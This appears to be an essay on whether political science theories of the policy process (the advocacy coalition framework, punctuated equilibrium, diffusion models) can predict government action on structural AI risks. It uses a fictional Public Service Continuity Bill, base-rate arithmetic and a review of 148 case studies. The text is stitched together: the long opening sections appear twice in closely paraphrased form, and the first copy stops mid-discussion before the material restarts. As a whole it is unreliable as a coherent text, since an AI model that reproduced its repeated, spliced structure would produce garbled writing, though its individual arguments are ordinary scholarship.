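# Can policy process theories predict action on structural AI risks?

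## What are structural AI risks, and what would it mean to predict action on them?

Policy process theories are general accounts of how public policies change or stay the same. Political scientists built them from long studies of subjects such as air pollution, nuclear power and government budgets, and use them mainly to explain what governments have already done. Structural AI risk, a newer idea, is the risk of harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, without any single accident or misuse. People who want governments to act on such harm would like to know in advance who will act, where and when. Whether the theories can predict this depends a good deal on what "prediction" means, and political scientists use the word in several senses.

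### Harm without a culprit

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents is incomplete. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, for instance to fake a voice in a fraud. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they suggest changing the person or machine at that step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe focused on situations where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk roughly unchanged. They compared these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing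 decisions to mobilise, which helped bring on the First World War even though the trains ran as intended.

Job applications are a more everyday example. Suppose applicants use chatbots to write more applications, employers buy software to screen them, and applicants respond by writing for the software and sending even more. Employers now learn less from each application, and people without the tools struggle to get an interview, even though every program works and no one has cheated. An applicant who goes back to writing by hand while the others keep using chatbots loses out.

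Existing incentives can also shape the AI system. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive. Accidents like this one have structural causes, which makes it hard to say where the category of structural risk ends. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns that reserving the label for risks with especially important structural causes leaves its boundaries vague. The definition at the top of this section is fairly narrow. It excludes the Uber crash but includes risks such as pressure on nuclear-armed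 states to strike early, markets that tip towards monopoly, and gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them.

With a structural risk there is often no one to sue and no product to recall, so someone with authority has to change the rules for everyone at once. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do that through regulation and liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle there was that regulators were short of money and competence. No such authority exists between countries, so states would have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, then find ways to monitor compliance and punish violations.

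An organisation with four policy staff that wanted rules of this kind could brief a parliamentary committee, answer a competition regulator's consultation, support a court case, or work in one province in the hope that others copy the result, but it could not do all of these well. Each option is a different venue, meaning an institution with authority to decide on an issue. A legal brief is of little use to a budget committee, for example, because each venue has its own language, participants and limits (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*).

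The organisation must also choose whom to approach. Most of the people worth approaching will belong to a policy subsystem, which is the set of officials, groups and experts who regularly deal with one policy topic in one territory. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (1991) argued that scholars should treat the subsystem, rather than the single institution, as their basic unit of study. In American air pollution policy, for example, the general public and most legislators cannot closely follow a debate over whether the ozone standard should be 0.08 or 0.10 parts per million, but specialists know when and where to intervene and will keep at it for years.

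Advocates already use political science to make decisions like these. *Pathways for Change* (2024), a guide to planning advocacy campaigns, presents ten theories that a strategy could be based on, including versions of all three discussed here.

### Three accounts of how policy moves

The advocacy coalition framework (ACF), which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, explains policy as the result of competition between coalitions that share beliefs and coordinate over years. Weible and Nohrstedt write in *The advocacy coalition framework* that a coalition is held together by its policy core beliefs, which are its basic positions on the topic and change less readily than its views on details. In AI policy, a core belief might be that a company must show a system is safe before releasing it, while the choice of which agency should check is a detail. Coalitions try to turn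 their beliefs into law before their opponents do the same, and the framework's proponents expect allies and opponents in a major controversy to stay the same for about a decade.

Punctuated equilibrium theory (PET), which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s, starts from the premise that governments cannot consider everything at once. They leave most issues to groups of specialists, called subsystems, which make small changes to policy. Institutional friction, meaning the rules and other obstacles that delay a government's response to a problem, also keeps policy stable. Occasionally an issue moves beyond its subsystem to the top of national politics and draws in new participants. The result can be a punctuation, a policy change far larger than the usual yearly adjustment.

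Diffusion models cover many governments at once. In policy diffusion, one government's adoption of a policy affects another's choice to adopt it. A government may learn from a neighbour's results, compete with it for investment, imitate it to gain respectability or yield to its pressure. The models estimate how likely a government is to adopt a policy, given its own characteristics and what others have already done. ACF, PET and diffusion research are all still current, and each has its own chapter in the fifth edition of *Theories of the Policy Process*, a standard handbook.

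A policy window is a short period in which major reform becomes possible. John Kingdon, who introduced the idea to political science in 1984, described three largely separate streams: problems, proposals and politics. The streams join in a window, when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists for it, and politicians see advantage in approving that proposal. Advocates like the idea, but Sabatier, who admired Kingdon's work, complained that the conditions that create windows needed more analysis. Without knowing those conditions, one can recognise a window only after it has opened.

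These three bodies of work also differ in kind. In *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (2011), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom distinguished between frameworks, theories and models, which scholars often confuse. A framework lists the elements an analyst should look at and how they relate in general. A theory adds assumptions about which elements matter for a particular question and how strongly, so that the analyst can explain a process and predict its outcome. A model makes precise assumptions about a few variables and derives precise predictions from them.

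Ostrom's work on shared resources shows how frameworks, theories and models differ. An analyst studying a fishing ground can use a framework to identify what to ask, such as who fishes, under what rules and with what information. A theory might add that each fisher weighs private gains and costs. A model that assumes unlimited entry and no communication clearly predicts a race to use up the fish, and both field studies and laboratory experiments strongly support that prediction. She thought such strong predictions were often possible where the situation is tightly constrained, happens once, and gives everyone complete information. A fight over AI legislation has none of these features. It runs for years, the participants keep changing, and some of them can rewrite the rules during the process.

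ACF was designed as a framework and contains narrower theories about coalitions, learning and policy change. PET started as a fairly tight theory, but Baumgartner and colleagues concede that it became vaguer and more like a framework as it grew more general. Diffusion research is closest to what Ostrom calls a model. The question "does ACF predict?" is therefore slightly malformed, because a framework is a list of things to look at, and only the hypotheses people state with its help can turn out false.

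### One bill, several kinds of prediction

Suppose a national legislature is considering a hypothetical Public Service Continuity Bill, which would require any ministry that hands work over to AI to keep enough trained staff to take the work back. The bill addresses a structural harm, since a state could lose the ability to run itself through a long series of savings that are each sensible on their own.

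A point prediction is a forecast of a particular event, such as a legislature passing a bill before the end of next year. Most people mean this when they ask for a prediction, but the proponents of PET decline to make point predictions. In the draft book chapter *Policy Punctuations*, they write that predicting particular events and the responses to them is "probably a fool's errand", at least at the present stage of the policy sciences.

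They offer a distributional prediction in its place, a forecast of how often changes of each size will occur across many cases. The reasoning takes a line of algebra. Let P be the level of some policy, such as yearly spending on AI oversight. If policy moves only by small adjustments, then

P(this year) = P(last year) + e

where e is the sum of many small, independent pushes, some upwards and some downwards. The pushes mostly cancel, and when an analyst collects the yearly changes from many programmes and plots them, they form the familiar bell curve. PET leads one to expect another shape, with more tiny changes than the bell curve allows, more enormous ones, and fewer of middling size. That is a real prediction, and a bold one. About the Continuity Bill it is silent. It implies that some AI policies will one day lurch, without saying which of them or in what year.

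A conditional prediction is a forecast of what becomes more likely if a stated condition holds. For example, if an automated benefits office fails in public while the bill's supporters have a text ready, the bill becomes more likely to pass. ACF's best-known hypothesis about major change also supports conditional predictions. In its original version, a significant shock from outside the subsystem is a "necessary, but not sufficient" cause of change in the core of a government programme. This gives a fairly firm forecast that there will be no major change without a shock, but a very weak forecast after one, because the core may or may not change. The four-person organisation can therefore use the hypothesis to judge when not to expect victory, but it is much less useful for judging when to expect it.

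All of these differ from explaining an outcome after the fact. If the bill passes, an analyst can write that the benefits scandal ended the specialists' control of the issue and let newcomers in. If it fails, the same analyst can write that institutional friction kept the scandal from changing policy. Either account might be correct and supported by interviews and documents, but neither shows that anyone could have predicted the result. Baumgartner and colleagues say that predictions about individual outcomes work only in areas and periods free of punctuations, or where the researcher already knows which campaigns succeeded.

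This is why it matters whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred theories that can be severely tested in this way, and Shockley applies his standard to PET. The point prediction about the bill is easy to falsify, because by the end of the year the bill either has become law or has not. Evidence that yearly policy changes follow a bell curve would count against PET's distributional claim. Conditional claims are harder to falsify. If a theory says a bill is more likely to pass after a scandal, one bill's failure does not refute it, and only a run of similar cases could.

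A claim can also become harder to falsify as scholars improve it. The original ACF hypothesis ruled out a change in the core of a programme without an outside shock. By 2007 the framework's proponents had recognised other routes to major change, and Weible and Nohrstedt revised the hypothesis to include them. It now requires an external shock, an internal shock, learning, a negotiated agreement, or some combination of these. The new version is very likely closer to the truth, but it rules out much less. A major AI law with none of those four in the years before it would be hard to find.

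Even a precise hypothesis may be hard to test. Greenberg, Miller, Mohr and colleagues (1977) argue in *Developing Public Policy Theory* that this is because policies take a long time to form, many people take part, and the effect of any one factor depends on the others. It is also hard to decide what counts as a change, since the same amendment can look trivial to one observer and huge to another. This is one reason the proponents of PET turned to whole distributions of changes, where they can judge each change against the others.

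### Whether a theory has to predict

Sabatier made the best-known case for asking more of the field. In 1991 he argued that the stages heuristic, the textbook picture in which policy passes through a sequence such as formulation, adoption and implementation, had outlived its usefulness, largely because it was not a causal theory. Nowlin (2011), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, reports a later and blunter version of the criticism, that a scheme without causal mechanisms is not a scientific theory at all. For the Continuity Bill, the stages place drafting before a vote but don't explain what would move the bill from one to the other.

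Sabatier set three criteria for a replacement. It should bring together most of what the field had learned about actors' interests and resources, institutional rules, social conditions, subsystems and technical information. It should also cover a significant part of the policy process and prove useful in a variety of empirical settings. He thought four approaches met these criteria, including Kingdon's and his own. He saw the chief task for the 1990s as applying such theories widely, refining the promising ones and rejecting those that failed.

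Successful forecasting is not one of the three criteria, so a theory could satisfy them all without correctly predicting a single vote. Sabatier did, however, describe a practical need for what amounts to conditional prediction. He noted that people who design policy assume that using certain levers will have certain effects, so they need to know how agencies, courts, legislators and interest groups will react.

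Others think the demand for prediction is misplaced. Baumgartner and colleagues hold that the ultimate aim of scholarship is understanding, and that a theory can provide it without predicting the next punctuation, much as one can understand why sandpiles collapse without knowing which grain will trigger the collapse. *How Should We Theorise Public Policy?* (2006) makes a more thorough objection. It argues that theories consisting of propositions make policymaking look scientific and so hide how contingent political reasoning is. It adds that they treat the problem as given, when much of politics is a dispute over what the problem is. This objection has some force for structural AI risk, where one side sees a loss of human control in what the other considers ordinary efficiency.

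I would not want to settle the dispute in general, and an organisation choosing between venues does not need to.

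## What are structural AI risks, and what would it mean to predict action on them?

Policy process theories are general accounts of how public policies change or stay the same. Political scientists built them from long studies of air pollution, nuclear power, government budgets and similar topics, and use them mainly to explain what governments have already done. Structural AI risk is a newer idea. It refers to harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from any single accident or misuse. People who want governments to act on such harm want to predict who will act, where and when. Whether the theories can help them do so depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction, and political scientists use the word in several senses.

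### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accident is incomplete. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, for instance to fake a voice in a fraud. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, which suggests changing the person or machine involved in that step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but still contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments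 into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped cause a war even though the trains ran exactly as intended.

Job applications are a more familiar example. Suppose applicants use chatbots to write more applications, employers buy software to screen them, and applicants respond by writing for the software and sending even more. Every program works and no one cheats, yet employers learn less from each letter, people without the tools struggle to get interviews, and an applicant who goes back to writing without a chatbot loses out.

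The influence also runs the other way, from existing incentives to the AI system. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive. Cases like this, where an accident has structural causes, make it hard to separate structural risks from accidents. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns that reserving the label for risks with especially important structural causes leaves its boundaries vague. A narrower definition, which requires harm "without any single accident or misuse", excludes the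 Uber crash. It still includes risks such as pressure on nuclear-armed states to escalate first in a crisis, markets that tip towards monopoly, and gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them.

Because a structural risk often has no culprit to sue and no product to recall, somebody with authority has to change the rules for everyone at once. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do that through regulation and liability, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle was regulators' lack of money and competence. No such authority exists between countries. States would have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, then find ways to monitor compliance and punish violations.

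An organisation with four policy staff that wants rules of this kind could brief a parliamentary committee, answer a competition regulator's consultation, support a court case, or work in one province in the hope that others copy the result. It could not do all of these well. Each option involves a different venue, meaning an institution with authority to decide on an issue. Each venue has its own language, participants and limits (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*), so a legal brief, for example, is of little use to a budget committee.

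The organisation must also choose whom to approach. Most of the people worth approaching will belong to a policy subsystem, the set of officials, groups and experts who regularly deal with one policy topic in one territory. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, argued that scholars should take the subsystem, rather than the single institution, as their basic unit of study. In his example of American air pollution policy, the general public and most legislators lack the information to judge whether the ozone standard should be 0.08 or 0.10 parts per million, whereas specialists know when and where to intervene and will keep doing so for years.

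Advocates already use political science to make decisions like these. *Pathways for Change* (2024), a guide for people planning advocacy campaigns, offers ten theories that a strategy could be based on, including the advocacy coalition framework, punctuated equilibrium theory and diffusion theory.

### Three accounts of how policy moves

The advocacy coalition framework (ACF), which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, explains policy as the result of competition between coalitions whose members share beliefs and coordinate over years. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt describe coalitions as held together by policy core beliefs, which are their basic positions on the topic and change less readily than their views on details. In AI policy, a core belief might be that a company must show a system is safe before releasing it, while the choice of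 which agency should check is a detail. Coalitions try to turn their beliefs into law before their opponents do, and the framework's proponents expect the allies and opponents in a major controversy to stay the same for about a decade.

Punctuated equilibrium theory (PET), which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s, starts from the premise that governments cannot pay attention to everything at once. They therefore leave most issues to subsystems of specialists, who adjust policy at the margins. Institutional friction, the rules and burdens that delay a government's response to a problem, also keeps policy stable. Occasionally an issue moves beyond its subsystem to the top of national politics and draws in new participants. The result can be a punctuation, a policy change far larger than the usual yearly adjustment.

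Diffusion models cover many governments at once. Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy affects whether another adopts it. A government may learn from a neighbour's results, compete with it for investment, imitate it to appear respectable or give in to its pressure. The models estimate how likely a government is to adopt a policy, given its own characteristics and what others have already done. ACF, PET and diffusion research are all still in use, and each has a chapter in the fifth edition of *Theories of the Policy Process*, a standard handbook.

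Discussions of timing often refer to policy windows, short periods in which major reform becomes possible. John Kingdon set out the idea in 1984, describing three largely separate streams: problems, proposals and politics. A window brings them together, so that people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists to address it, and politicians see an advantage in approving that proposal. The idea is popular with advocates, but Sabatier, who admired Kingdon's work, complained that the conditions that create windows needed more analysis. Without knowing those conditions, one can recognise a window only once it has opened.

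It also matters that these bodies of work differ in kind. In *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2011) distinguished frameworks, theories and models, which scholars often treat as the same. In her terms, a framework lists the elements an analyst should look at and how they relate in general. A theory adds assumptions about which elements matter for a particular question and how strongly, so that the analyst can explain a process and predict its outcome. A model makes precise assumptions about a few variables to derive precise predictions.

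Ostrom's work on shared resources shows the difference between a framework, a theory and a model. An analyst using a framework to study a fishing ground asks who fishes, under what rules and with what information. A theory might add that each fisher weighs private gains and costs. A model then assumes unlimited entry and no communication, and clearly predicts a race to use up the fish. Both field studies and laboratory experiments strongly support that prediction. Ostrom thought such strong predictions were often possible when a situation is tightly constrained, happens once, and gives everyone complete information. A fight over AI legislation has none of these features. It lasts for years, the participants keep changing, and some of them can change the rules along the way.

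ACF is named and designed as a framework, and it contains narrower theories about coalitions, learning and policy change. PET started as a fairly tight theory, but Baumgartner and colleagues concede that it became vaguer and more like a framework as it grew more general. Diffusion research is closest to what Ostrom calls a model. Asking whether ACF predicts is therefore slightly the wrong question, because a framework is a list of things to look at and can't be false in the way that a hypothesis formed with its help can.

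### One bill, several kinds of prediction

Suppose a national legislature is considering a fictional Public Service Continuity Bill, which would require any ministry that hands work over to AI to keep enough trained staff to take the work back. The bill addresses a structural harm, because a state could lose the ability to run itself through a long series of savings that were each sensible on their own.

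A point prediction is a forecast of a particular event, such as the legislature passing the bill before the end of next year. Most people have this in mind when they ask for a prediction, but the proponents of PET decline to give one. The draft book chapter *Policy Punctuations* calls predicting particular events and the responses to them "probably a fool's errand", at least at the present stage of the policy sciences.

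They offer a distributional prediction in its place, a forecast of how often changes of each size will occur across many cases. The reasoning takes a line of algebra. Let P be the level of some policy, such as yearly spending on AI oversight. If policy moves only by small adjustments, then

P(this year) = P(last year) + e

where e is the sum of many small, independent pushes, some upwards and some downwards. The pushes mostly cancel, and when an analyst collects the yearly changes from many programmes and plots them, they form the familiar bell curve. PET leads one to expect another shape, with more tiny changes than the bell curve allows, more enormous ones, and fewer of middling size. That is a real prediction, and a bold one. It has no bearing on the fate of the Continuity Bill. It implies that some policies will one day lurch, without saying which of them or in what year.

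A conditional prediction is a forecast of what becomes more likely if a stated condition holds. For example, if an automated benefits office fails in public while the bill's supporters have a text ready, the bill becomes more likely to pass. ACF's best-known hypothesis about major change is also conditional. In its original version, a significant shock from outside the subsystem is a "necessary, but not sufficient" cause of change in the core of a government programme. This gives a fairly firm forecast that there will be no major change without a shock, but only a very weak forecast after one, because the core may or may not change. The hypothesis would therefore mainly help the four-person organisation know when not to expect victory.

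Explaining an outcome afterward is different from predicting it. If the bill passes, an analyst can write that the benefits scandal broke the specialists' hold on the issue and let newcomers in. If it fails, the same analyst can write that institutional friction kept the scandal from changing policy. Either account might well be correct and supported by interviews and documents, but neither would show that anyone could have known the result beforehand. Baumgartner and colleagues say that predictions about individual outcomes work only in areas and periods free of punctuations, or where the researcher already knows which campaigns succeeded.

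A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred theories that could be severely tested in this way, and Shockley applies this standard to PET in a paper on the theory. The point prediction about the bill is easy to falsify, because by the end of the year the law either exists or does not. Evidence that yearly policy changes follow a bell curve would count against PET's distributional claim. Conditional claims are harder to falsify. If one bill fails after a scandal, that does not refute the claim that a scandal makes passage more likely, and only a run of similar cases could.

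A claim can also become harder to falsify as scholars improve it. The original ACF hypothesis ruled out any change in the core of a programme without an outside shock. By 2007 the framework's proponents had recognised other routes to major change, and Weible and Nohrstedt reworded the hypothesis to match. Under the new version, major change requires an external shock, an internal shock, learning, a negotiated agreement, or some combination of them. This is very likely closer to the truth, but it rules out much less. It would be hard to find a major AI law that had none of those four in the years before it.

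Even a precise hypothesis may be difficult to test. Greenberg, Miller, Mohr and colleagues (1977) argue in *Developing Public Policy Theory* that this is because policies take a long time to form, many people take part, and the effect of any one factor depends on the others. It is also hard to decide what counts as a change, since the same amendment can look trivial to one observer and huge to another. This is one reason the proponents of PET turned to whole distributions of changes, where they can judge each change against all the rest.

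### Whether a theory has to predict

Sabatier (1991) influentially argued that the field needed more than the stages heuristic, the textbook picture in which policy passes through a sequence such as formulation, adoption and implementation. He thought the heuristic had outlived its usefulness, largely because it was not a causal theory. Nowlin's (2011) review article *Theories of the Policy Process*, which shares the handbook's title, reports a later and blunter version of the criticism, that a scheme without causal mechanisms is not a scientific theory. For example, the heuristic places the drafting of the Continuity Bill before a vote on it, but doesn't explain what would move the bill from one stage to the other.

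Sabatier set three criteria for a replacement. It should bring together most of what the field had learned about actors' interests and resources, institutional rules and social conditions, as well as policy subsystems and technical information. It should cover a significant part of the policy process. And it should be useful in a variety of empirical settings. He thought four approaches qualified, including Kingdon's and his own. He saw the main task for the 1990s as applying such theories widely, refining the promising ones and rejecting those that failed.

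A theory could satisfy all three criteria without correctly predicting a single vote. Practical use, however, requires conditional prediction. Sabatier noted that people who design policy assume that pushing certain levers will have certain effects, so they need to know how agencies, courts, legislators and interest groups will react.

Others think it is a mistake to demand prediction from these theories. Baumgartner and colleagues hold that the ultimate aim of scholarship is understanding, and that a theory can provide it without predicting the next punctuation, much as one can understand why sandpiles collapse without knowing which grain will trigger the collapse. The 2006 article *How Should We Theorise Public Policy?* makes a more thorough objection. It argues that theories consisting of propositions make policymaking look scientific, which hides how contingent political reasoning is.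 It also argues that scholars who think of policy as problem solving pass too quickly over how people come to define the problem. The objection has some force for structural AI risk, where one side may see a loss of human control and the other may see ordinary efficiency.

An organisation choosing between venues can leave that dispute to the scholars. It needs only a prediction it can use, not a good theory. The prediction must be recorded before the event and be specific enough for supporters and critics to agree afterwards whether it came true. With ACF, that means saying in advance which clauses of the Continuity Bill belong to the policy core and how bad a scandal must be to count as a shock.

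It also has to beat the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases. If five in every hundred bills of this type become law, someone with no theory can predict that every bill will fail and be right 95% of the time. A theory that picked out ten bills, three of which passed, would be far more useful, even though each of the ten was still more likely to fail than pass. Forecasters have scoring methods that reward this ability to identify the bills with a better chance of passing.

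To choose where to work, the organisation needs to forecast how much difference its own effort would make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its work would raise the bill's chance of passing from 5 to 7 per cent, and the chance of a regulator adopting an equally good rule from 30 to 40 per cent. The regulator is the better choice, because the organisation would add ten points there and only two in the legislature. If a scandal doubled the bill's chances but the staff could still add only two or three points, the regulator would remain the better choice. If their work in the legislature would now add fifteen points, they should move there at once. This difference is harder to estimate than the chance of passage. A high chance of passage can even be a reason to work elsewhere, since a bill that is nearly certain to pass doesn't need the organisation's help.

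## Can the advocacy coalition framework say which side will win?

Scholars who use the advocacy coalition framework do not directly forecast who will win, which is what an organisation choosing between the Continuity Bill and other work would like to know. They offer hypotheses about who will stay on which side, what must happen before the core of a policy can change, and who can prevent the change. Researchers have tested some of these hypotheses against a good number of cases, with uneven results.

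### How a coalition turns beliefs into law

The framework assumes that people in politics pursue goals but cannot process all the relevant information, so they filter it through what they already believe. Weible and Nohrstedt describe three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies across topics, such as how far the state should restrain private business. Policy core beliefs apply only within one subsystem, and secondary beliefs cover narrower matters such as budgets and deadlines. A supporter of the Continuity Bill might have a deep core belief that citizens must be able to hold officials to account, a policy core belief that ministries should never depend on AI they could not replace, and a secondary belief that a tenth of the old staff is enough. Proponents of the framework expect people to give up secondary beliefs first, so an opponent who concedes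 the staffing figure has changed position only slightly.

Allies who agree on the policy core can coordinate with little effort. Some only share information and adjust their own plans, while others write a joint plan and carry it out. A coalition may include legislators, agency staff, scientists, journalists and companies. Researchers usually find between one and five coalitions in a subsystem. In some subsystems, rival coalitions alternate in winning for decades, while in others one coalition dominates and its opponents are disorganised or absent.

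People also tend to remember losses more than gains. Proponents of the framework expect this to produce a "devil shift", in which each side exaggerates how powerful and malicious the other is. The devil shift helps keep a coalition together, because members who fear the other side think doing nothing is too risky. It also gives us reason to distrust participants' forecasts. For example, campaigners may be sincere but wrong when they tell a funder that industry lobbyists are about to defeat a bill.

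Weible and Nohrstedt list six resources that a coalition can use: legal authority to make the decision, public opinion, information, supporters it can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. The framework has no common measure for these resources, so we can't add them up for each side and predict that the larger total will win. A minister with the power to sign an order may sign it however much the public sympathises with the other side, or may back down once that sympathy shows up in polls. By 2012 scholars had only recently begun to study the resources empirically.

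Self-interest complicates the count further, and critics have long complained that research on the framework neglects it. In response, *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Pechmann and Hinkel, 2026) introduces the idea of "material beliefs", so that analysts can follow how people seeking something for themselves deal with people seeking something for society.

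Experience can also lead a coalition to make lasting changes to its beliefs or intentions, which is called policy-oriented learning. The framework's proponents expect opposing coalitions to learn from each other mostly when conflict is moderate, since people ignore an issue when there is little conflict and defend their positions when it is intense. They also expect learning to be easier in prestigious forums governed by professional norms, and on problems with accepted data, especially problems about nature rather than society. Policy brokers, who care mainly about keeping conflict tolerable and finding a reasonable solution, may learn first and then help the two sides learn.

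The evidence on learning is mixed. Learning inside a coalition tends to reinforce what its members already believe. On learning between opponents, Weible and Nohrstedt cite a study of Danish pharmacy policy in which people revised their policy core beliefs as well as their secondary ones, which the framework's proponents had not expected. Even real learning may not change policy. In *When does policy learning lead to policy change?*, Plümer distinguishes changes in beliefs, preferences and policy output, and describes one path on which only beliefs change.

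The framework treats policies as the winning coalition's beliefs put into practice, so policies, like beliefs, have layers. A change to a programme's policy core is major, while a change to its secondary aspects is minor. To win fully, a coalition has to change the core.

### From one cause to four

Sabatier's original framework contained two hypotheses about major change. Under the first, which one might call the shock hypothesis, an outside shock is necessary for major change but not sufficient. Under the second, the power hypothesis, the core of a programme stays as it is while the coalition that created it remains in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes a change, as when a national parliament overrules a province.

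The power hypothesis has kept its wording, while the revised shock hypothesis allows four pathways to major change:

- An external event happens outside the subsystem's topic or territory. A recession or a change of government would count.
- An internal event happens within the subsystem, such as a scandal or a policy failure. People can more easily blame someone for it, which tends to hurt whoever was in charge.
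- Learning changes the beliefs of the dominant coalition, or of rivals on both sides.
- A negotiated agreement settles the dispute. The most important condition for one is a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present situation unacceptable and neither has another venue to turn to.

The revised version is harder to refute, and a worked example with invented numbers shows what that does to its value as a forecast. Suppose that researchers observe several subsystems for a combined 100 subsystem-years, where one subsystem-year is one subsystem observed for one year. They find major change in 10 of those years. They find at least one pathway in 80 of them, including all 10 with major change. The revised hypothesis passes this test perfectly. But someone who had never heard of pathways would put the chance of major change in any year at 10%, and someone who saw a pathway could raise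 that only to 10 in 80, or 12.5%. In general, when a condition is necessary for change,

P(change, given the condition) = P(change) / P(condition)

so seeing the condition is informative only if the condition is rare. The forecaster does gain something in the 20 years without a pathway, because major change is then out of the question. Most years are not like that.

Suppose instead that external shocks, strictly defined, occurred in only 20 of the 100 years, and that 6 of the 10 major changes came in those years. The original shock hypothesis would be false, because 4 changes happened without a shock. Yet the chance of major change, 10% overall, would be 30% in a year with a shock and 5% in a year without one. Read as a statement about odds, the original hypothesis would therefore help a forecaster more than the true one.

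Defenders of the framework can reasonably answer that its purpose is to explain change, and that keeping a mistaken claim because it was easy to test would be odd. Evidence had also prompted revisions before. In *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier (1994) reviewed six case studies from Canada and the United States, judged them generally supportive, and still drew several revisions from them. Weible and Nohrstedt also did not claim that any pathway was enough to cause change. In their account, a coalition has to exploit the opening a pathway creates, probably by gaining resources from it, and they concede that theory explains little about how coalitions do this.

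This is a good defence of the revision as an explanation. But forecasting requires the missing part, which would separate the openings that lead to policy change from those that don't.

### What 148 policy processes show

Pierce, Peterson and Hicks (2017), in *Policy Change*, reviewed how 67 journal articles published between 2007 and 2014 used the framework's theory of policy change. The articles covered 148 policy processes, from badger culling in Britain to land use in Wisconsin. Policy changed in 131 and stayed the same in 17. The counts below come from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of study notes on the review. They include change imposed by a higher jurisdiction as a fifth pathway, and a case can have more than one pathway.

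| Pathway | Policy changed (131 cases) | Policy stayed the same (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| External event | 78 (60%) | 10 (59%) |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 2 (12%) |
| Imposed by a higher jurisdiction | 20 (15%) | 0 |
| Internal event | 13 (10%) | 1 (6%) |
| At least one pathway | 123 (94%) | 12 (71%) |

External events were about as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed. If these cases were representative, knowing that an external event had occurred would be almost no help in predicting whether policy would change.

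The cases are almost certainly not representative. Policy changed in 89% of them, and no real subsystem changes at close to that rate in an ordinary year. Scholars mostly write about policies that changed, and when they write about one that didn't, it may well be because a shock had led people to expect a change. The invented example above depended on knowing about all 100 years, including those in which nothing happened, and this literature covers very few such years. Within the sample, the chance of change is 91% when a pathway is found, compared with 89% overall.

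The review does support dropping the original shock hypothesis, since 10 of the 28 changes that scholars labelled major came without an external event. The revised hypothesis is harder to judge. The original articles identified no pathway for eight of the 131 changes, but these aren't clear counterexamples. A pathway may have existed without being mentioned, and the hypothesis covers only major changes, while few of the articles made clear whether a change was major.

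Other differences are more suggestive. Events had reinforced the dominant coalition's beliefs in 10 of the 17 cases without policy change, compared with 32 of the 131 cases with change. The dominant coalition changed its beliefs in 29 of the cases with change but in none of the 17 without. At the same rate, about four of the 17 would have included such a shift. Policy brokers and hurting stalemates were also absent from the 17. These are small numbers, and the scholars who described the cases knew how each one had ended. The pattern is also hard to use for forecasting, because an advocate who can already see that the dominant coalition has changed its beliefs can probably expect a new policy without the theory.

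Pierce, Peterson and Hicks acknowledged reasons to doubt that the categories measure what they should. Public opinion counts both as an external event and as a coalition's resource. When a new venue opens, one scholar may record it as a new venue and another as intervention by a higher jurisdiction. Scholars also have trouble deciding which coalition is dominant and drawing the boundary of a national subsystem, without which they cannot call any event external. Many of the studies also ignored timing and sequence. If nobody recorded whether the learning came before or after the new policy, the learning cannot serve as evidence that the policy was predictable.

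The reviewers' coding was reasonably but not highly reliable. Pierce's conference abstract, *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reports that coders agreed at least 80% of the time on every item. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was above 0.4, a level Pierce describes as moderate.

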